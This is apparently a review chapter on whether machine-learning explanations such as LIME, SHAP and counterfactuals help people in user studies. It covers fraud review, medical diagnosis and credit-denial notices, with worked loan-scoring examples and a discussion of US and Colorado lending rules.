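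In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well crowd workers judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One explanation was based on a claim's wording and another on its social context, such as who had shared it. When the two explanations agreed, people detected misinformation better than with either one alone. When they conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some participants responded to the conflict by looking for more evidence, while others relied on what they already believed.

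### What counts as useful

An explanation is useful for a task if people who receive it perform measurably better than people who receive only the model's output. Without that comparison, any improvement may be due to the output alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, raise this problem with an experiment in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better than they had without the system, but no one tested them with the model's predictions alone.

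Researchers test explanations with three main kinds of task. In the simplest, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. This task is easy to run and has a definite right answer, but hardly anyone needs to do it at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at this task did not predict whether the same explanations helped people with a real task.

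In a second kind of task, participants look for something the researchers have planted in the model, such as a fault. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people tried to identify the goal from four types of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time with a video of what the program had done in a similar situation during training, but only 22.5 per cent of the time with a feature attribution, a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move. When they saw this map for the program that was trying to lose a life, they most often answered that its goal was to eat dots.

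The third kind of task is closest to practice. Participants make a decision with the model's prediction, either with or without an explanation. If there are two possible answers, their accuracy is

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

where p is the share of predictions that are correct, r is how often people follow a correct prediction, and w is how often they follow a wrong one. The last quantity, w, measures over-reliance. Suppose that the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and that people follow it 70 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is 0.8·0.7 + 0.2·0.3 = 62 per cent. If an explanation persuades them to follow it 90 per cent of the time, again regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy rises to 74 per cent. They have become no better at spotting errors, and they now accept more of them. An experiment therefore has to report r and w separately.

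People's own reports of whether an explanation helped them can be misleading. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and of how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. When participants were given a written description of the program's next move, their more confident answers were less often correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation significantly increased their confidence. Three specialists reported that *XALIGN*, a tool that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side, helped them avoid trusting predictions too much, but the evaluation did not test their decisions.

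### Experiments with experts

The most relevant test of LIME and SHAP was at a company that screens online purchases for fraud. Its model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked three of these analysts to review past transactions under seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. In the explanation conditions, they saw the six features with the largest scores. In one control condition they saw random features instead, and in another they saw irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

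The main measure of quality was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase's value, and a blocked legitimate purchase as 0.8 times its value. The average times include ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
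|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| … and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| … and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| … and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| … and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

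The model's score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly change the revenue lost or the accuracy, whichever method produced it, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for tree models) made the analysts significantly slower. Genuine explanations led to no better results than random or irrelevant ones, even though the analysts rated the random and irrelevant ones lower and so could tell that something was wrong with them. Yet the analysts felt sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

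These results are compatible with a modest benefit or harm. With a fraud rate of 15 per cent, each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop in the share of frauds caught, from 49 to about 39 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations.

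The same analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which had the opposite result. The model's score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In that experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent, the analysts could not pass on doubtful cases, and success was measured by accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. At the real fraud rate, approving every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table.

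Medical studies have found small gains or none. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent with an explanation added. The gain is statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

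All the dermatologists saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time. The result also does not carry over directly to LIME or SHAP, because Chanda and colleagues trained their model on explanations written by dermatologists so that it could point out the characteristics doctors look for.

An experiment with SmoothGrad found no such gain. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a SmoothGrad map as well. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though here too the readings with the map came last and could have benefited from practice. The study was one of only eight, out of about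 51, that the review judged to have a low risk of bias.

### Over-reliance, and whether disagreement reduces it

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. In a simulated clinical setting, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led clinicians to rely far too heavily on the AI, although they could help when combined with highlighted image regions. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether its correctness matched that of the advice, so a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis does harm, as does a poor reason for a right one. Other experiments have found no effect in either direction. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that feature-based explanations, similar examples or a combination of the two improved reliance compared with advice alone.

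If showing people only the reasons for a prediction biases them towards accepting it, also showing them reasons against it might reduce that bias. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this idea by asking 178 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and the same predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group saw only the predictions. A second also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting each prediction. A third saw these words, then another model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. A fourth saw the words for and against the prediction according to the first model alone.

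The third group followed the wrong predictions significantly less often than the second and fourth groups, so seeing evidence on both sides does not by itself explain the benefit. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, a single explanation did not increase over-reliance compared with the prediction alone.

It is less clear that people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The model was right on only 60 per cent of these reviews. If people had followed it 10 percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, they would have lost 0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2 points of accuracy by the formula above, which would be hard to detect with about 45 people per group. General distrust could therefore produce much the same result. The third group also learned that another model had made the opposite prediction, and no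 group saw that prediction without its explanation, so the effect may come more from the conflicting predictions than from the conflicting explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, aimed to separate the display of disagreement from the quality of the advice. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

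When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

Neither experiment showed people two attribution methods that disagreed about the same prediction. Reingold and colleagues varied the model, and Mishra and colleagues varied the type of data. But the second result suggests a risk in showing LIME and SHAP together. A loan officer who sees them agree may become more willing to accept the model's decision, although the agreement is about how the model reached its score and isn't direct evidence that the applicant will repay.

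## Which explanations can people act on?

The fraud analysts and doctors in these experiments were deciding somebody else's case. A refused loan applicant has to decide what to do about her own finances, often with nothing but the explanation to go on. Actionability is whether the recipient of an explanation can do something useful with what it says, and different recipients need different things:

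- A developer wants to fix the model. The measure is how many planted faults developers find and correct with the explanation's help.
- A professional wants to decide a case well. The measure is how much better the decisions are with the explanation than without it.
- An applicant wants a different outcome. The measure is whether she can make the changes the explanation points to, at what cost, and whether the model then accepts her.

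One person may be able to act on an explanation that is useless to another. A developer who learns that a loan model relies on postcodes can remove that field, but few applicants could move house to get a loan.

### What doctors and teachers would do

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers, which averaged 72 minutes. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. They all looked at a mock screen and thought aloud about what they would do next. The researchers used 737 quotations from the interviews to compile a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions.

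Only two of the 12 categories resemble what attributions and counterfactuals provide: the variables behind an output and the outcomes other inputs would produce. The rest include where the data came from, who built the system, what colleagues decided in the same case, and how quickly someone would respond to a reported error. Participants most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines and state teaching standards.

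The 60 actions consist of 13 interactions with the system, 17 external actions such as calling a pharmacist, and 30 mental actions such as comparing the output with other knowledge. Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, external actions 270 times and interactions 200 times. The interview format probably widened the gap, because participants were thinking aloud in front of a screen that did not respond to clicks.

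Designers who use the catalogue state which information should lead which users to take which action, so their claim that an explanation is useful can be tested. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a system that shows child-welfare workers a risk score. Its designers may expect the score to change which cases the workers investigate. If the workers mostly use it to start a conversation with a colleague, the designers were wrong and could add information about colleagues' earlier decisions.

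This example is hypothetical, and its test would show only that an action follows, not that the action is good. One doctor responded to information about the model's variables by saying "I think I would trust the application more", which the catalogue counts as an action. A test therefore also has to measure whether decisions improve. The interviews didn't include patients or students, who are affected by the decisions.

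### Important features and changeable ones

Suppose that a bank scores applicants as follows, with all amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends at 60 points:

score = 60 + income − 12·(past defaults) − 4·(card balance) − 3·(personal loans)

An applicant with a score of 52 is compared below with an approved applicant who has 76.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Approved applicant | Points lost | Change needed to reach 60 |
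|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past defaults | 1 | 0 | 12 | remove the default |
| Card balance | £5,000 | £3,000 | 8 | repay £2,000 |
| Income | £30,000 | £34,000 | 4 | earn £8,000 more |
| Personal loans | £2,000 | £2,000 | 0 | repay £2,667, more than she owes |

The model is linear, so occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all agree on the points lost. They correctly rank the default first, but she cannot undo it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for FinRegLab, that an applicant's number of past defaults generally falls only when a default is more than seven years old. A counterfactual that removes the default would change the model's decision, but she cannot act on it. She could earn £8,000 more, but that would take a 27 per cent rise in income.

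Repaying £2,000 of the card balance looks like the best option, but its effect depends on where she gets the money. If she takes out a personal loan to repay the card, one balance falls while the other rises. When she repays r thousand pounds and borrows a share c of it, her score rises by

4r − 3cr = r(4 − 3c)

If she uses only savings, c is 0 and repaying £2,000 gives her the 8 points she needs. If she borrows half, she has to repay £3,200. If she borrows all of it, she would have to repay £8,000, which is more than the £5,000 she owes on the card. A counterfactual that changes only the card balance ignores where the money comes from, so it can overstate the gain. An explanation can also understate the gain, because repaying a card improves both the current balance and the average balance over the year, and the explanation may change only one of them.

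Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that recourse should specify actions and use a causal model to work out their effects on the other features. That model is hard to obtain because, as Blattner and colleagues note, lending data alone cannot reveal the causal relationships between features. The data may show that card and loan balances often change together, but not how this applicant's loan balances will change if she pays off her card.

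Her plan can also fail if the bank changes its model or its threshold while she is saving. Repaying exactly £2,000 brings her to 60 points, so the bank would refuse her again if it raised the threshold to 62. Counterfactual methods that look for the smallest change are especially vulnerable to this, because the change they suggest is barely enough for acceptance. Repaying £2,500 would have left enough margin. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

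| Property of the advice | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Validity | share of applicants whom the model accepts after the proposed changes |
| Feasibility | share of changes that go in a possible direction and stay within the range seen in real applicants over the same period |
| Cost | total distance moved, for example in percentiles of each feature |
| Plausibility | distance from the changed application to the nearest real ones |
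| Causal effect | change in the score once the other features have responded, estimated with a causal model or observed in follow-up data |
| Validity after an update | share of applicants who made the changes and whom the new model accepts |

Percentiles put pounds and years on one scale, but they measure effort only roughly. Moving up ten percentiles in income may be much harder than moving down ten in card debt, and harder for some people than for others.

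### Using counterfactuals as the baseline

One way to make attributions more useful as advice is to choose a baseline the applicant could plausibly reach. This is the idea behind CF-SHAP, which researchers at the bank JPMorgan developed. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, compute it in three steps:

1. Find accepted cases in the training data that are close to the applicant. The main experiments use the nearest 100.
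2. Calculate SHAP scores with these cases as the baseline.
3. For each feature, report whether the average of the accepted cases is above or below the applicant's value.

The last step supplies a direction, which Shapley values alone cannot reliably provide, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for recourse.

Suppose the accepted cases most like the loan applicant also have one default each, and on average an income of £31,000, a card balance of £2,500 and £2,000 in personal loans. Their average score is 63. Compared with them, she loses 10 points for her card balance, 1 for her income and none for the default. The advice to reduce her card balance is sensible, but the explanation no longer lists the default, even though she would have been accepted without it.

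To test CF-SHAP, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who change only the top k features that count against them. The applicants move each of these features in the suggested direction, in random proportions, until the model accepts them. The total change is the number of percentiles moved across all the features. The table shows the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP led to a smaller total change than ordinary SHAP, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one. The version of ordinary SHAP used here took accepted cases in general as its baseline, which made it the strongest competitor.

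| Features the applicant may change | Home-equity credit | LendingClub | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

CF-SHAP did better on both credit datasets when applicants could change at least two features, and slightly to moderately worse when they could change only one. Most of the gains are small. If there were no ties, a gain of 6.4 would mean that CF-SHAP gave the easier route in about 53 per cent of cases. The results also depend on the number of neighbours. With only one neighbour, the result for five features on the home-equity data fell to −31.7.

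Some of the advantage may come from the directions in which features were changed rather than from the baseline. CF-SHAP gave each applicant her own directions, while ordinary SHAP had to use one direction per feature for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. The simulation also allowed any feature to change, so a short route to acceptance could involve changing something like a past default. The results show that a nearby baseline can shorten the simulated route, but real applicants might not be able to follow it.

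### What lenders have to tell applicants

American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so a lender's choice of explanation method can determine which reasons an applicant reads. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules discourage giving more than four reasons.

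The commentary doesn't require a single method for choosing the reasons a lender gives. One of its examples compares the applicant with the average of people at or just above the passing score, and another compares her with the average of all applicants. The rules therefore allow two lenders with identical models to use different baselines and give the same applicant different reasons.

Some of the guidance on complex models has changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had warned lenders against using standard checklists to misrepresent the reasons for a refusal, according to The Financial Brand's *Banks*. In 2025, the Bureau withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars on refusal notices, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had covered neutral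 practices with discriminatory results. Neither step changed the duty to give accurate reasons or the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently.

Accurate reasons for a credit denial may not reveal unfairness. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A denial notice that lists rental history as a reason could describe the model correctly without showing what that history is a proxy for.

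From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Unlike a list of principal reasons, a full list of the data does not depend on an attribution method. The state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

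### Do credit tools give the same reasons?

Blattner and colleagues tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on real credit records from 2009 to 2017. Their models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. They selected 3,000 credit-card applicants to whom a gradient-boosted model gave a default risk above 10 per cent, and had each tool produce four reasons per applicant.

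On average, two tools shared 1.76 of their four reasons for the logistic regression and only 0.74 for the complex models. That is more than chance, since lists drawn at random from hundreds of features would share almost none. But if a lender using a complex model switched tools, an applicant would still typically get three or four different reasons.

To check the reasons against the model, the researchers looked for other applicants with similar values for the same four features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should refuse most of those applicants too. The researchers also changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and ran the model again.

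| Tools, on the complex models | Neighbours accepted | Applicants accepted after the change | Reasons two tools share, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by signed score | 4% | 13% | 1.79 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.31 |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | – |

The SHAP tools in the table, which did much better than LIME, chose the features that pushed the applicant's risk up the most. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute score, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. For these two tools, the model accepted 15 to 24 per cent of the neighbours. Two of the three LIME tools also used absolute scores, which may explain some of LIME's poor result.

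Lenders usually translate features into broader reasons, such as "delinquency", before they write to applicants. Blattner and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among the accurate tools disappears once broader categories and correlations are taken into account. The counts support this only for very broad categories. For the signed SHAP tools, overlap rose from 1.79 to only 2.25 with 14 categories based on the type of information, but to 3.10 with four categories based on the loan product. An applicant would learn very little from a reason as broad as "credit card".

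In the study, the tools also had to produce a path to acceptance within 12 months. The researchers told the companies which features could change, in which direction, and how much they usually changed in a year.

| Model | Average changes proposed | Applicants accepted after them | Changes beyond the range seen in the data | Applicants whose reasons and path share no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
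| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% | 34% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% | 25% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% | 37% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% | 36% |

For the gradient-boosted trees, one tool got 98 per cent of the applicants accepted, but it proposed an average of 235 changes for each. The tools' paths differed even more than their reasons did. Depending on the model, two tools' paths had no feature in common for 62 to 88 per cent of applicants.

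These results may be too pessimistic about applicants who narrowly missed the threshold, because the sample included people far above a 10 per cent risk. The companies also had no information about which features tend to change together. In a model with hundreds of overlapping features, changing a few alone has little effect, but a real repayment would change many at once.

### How one bank's procedure chooses reasons

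Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for these notices. It groups related features into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value against an approved profile, and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of reasons, the procedure always picks the list with the best score on one version of faithfulness correlation, so a bank would learn nothing new by checking its notices with that metric.

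They argue that the approved profile should be close to the threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, and where she fell short. The bank's procedure allows a profile near the threshold, but its published illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature. Using such a favourable profile can change the main reason for refusal. Compared with someone who has an income of £50,000, a card balance of £1,000, no loans and no defaults, the applicant with the default loses 20 points for her income, 16 for her card balance and only 12 for the default.

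Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to a risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
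| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the applicant's credit use figure were a reporting error, she would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either listed factor. Colorado's requirement to show all the data would give her another chance to find the error.

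Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. A notice based on this ranking would list credit history and credit use, but correcting both removes only 4 points, less than the 5.5 from correcting late payments and inquiries. The best pair is late payments and either of the interacting factors, which removes 7 points, and neither ranking selects it. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects would give neither any weight. They conclude that a lender must justify how it treats interactions by the purpose of the notice, and they do not offer a rule to replace Shapley values.

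### Accurate reasons and helpful advice

These notices are meant to discourage discrimination, help people correct errors, and teach them how to improve an application. Accurate reasons can discourage discrimination even if the applicant can't change any of them. For the applicant with the default, a list of only changeable features would omit what may be the main reason she was refused, and the commentary forbids omitting a main reason.

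Advice to a loan applicant has to leave out features she can't change, such as a past default. Unlike a list of reasons, it also has to account for what she can afford, how her debts will change and how long the lender will keep its present model. A lender could therefore compute the reasons and the advice separately and send her both lists. It would state which comparison produced the reasons, how long the advice is valid and what the advice assumes. If the lender found no realistic path to approval within a year, it could say so and tell her when the default will stop counting against her.
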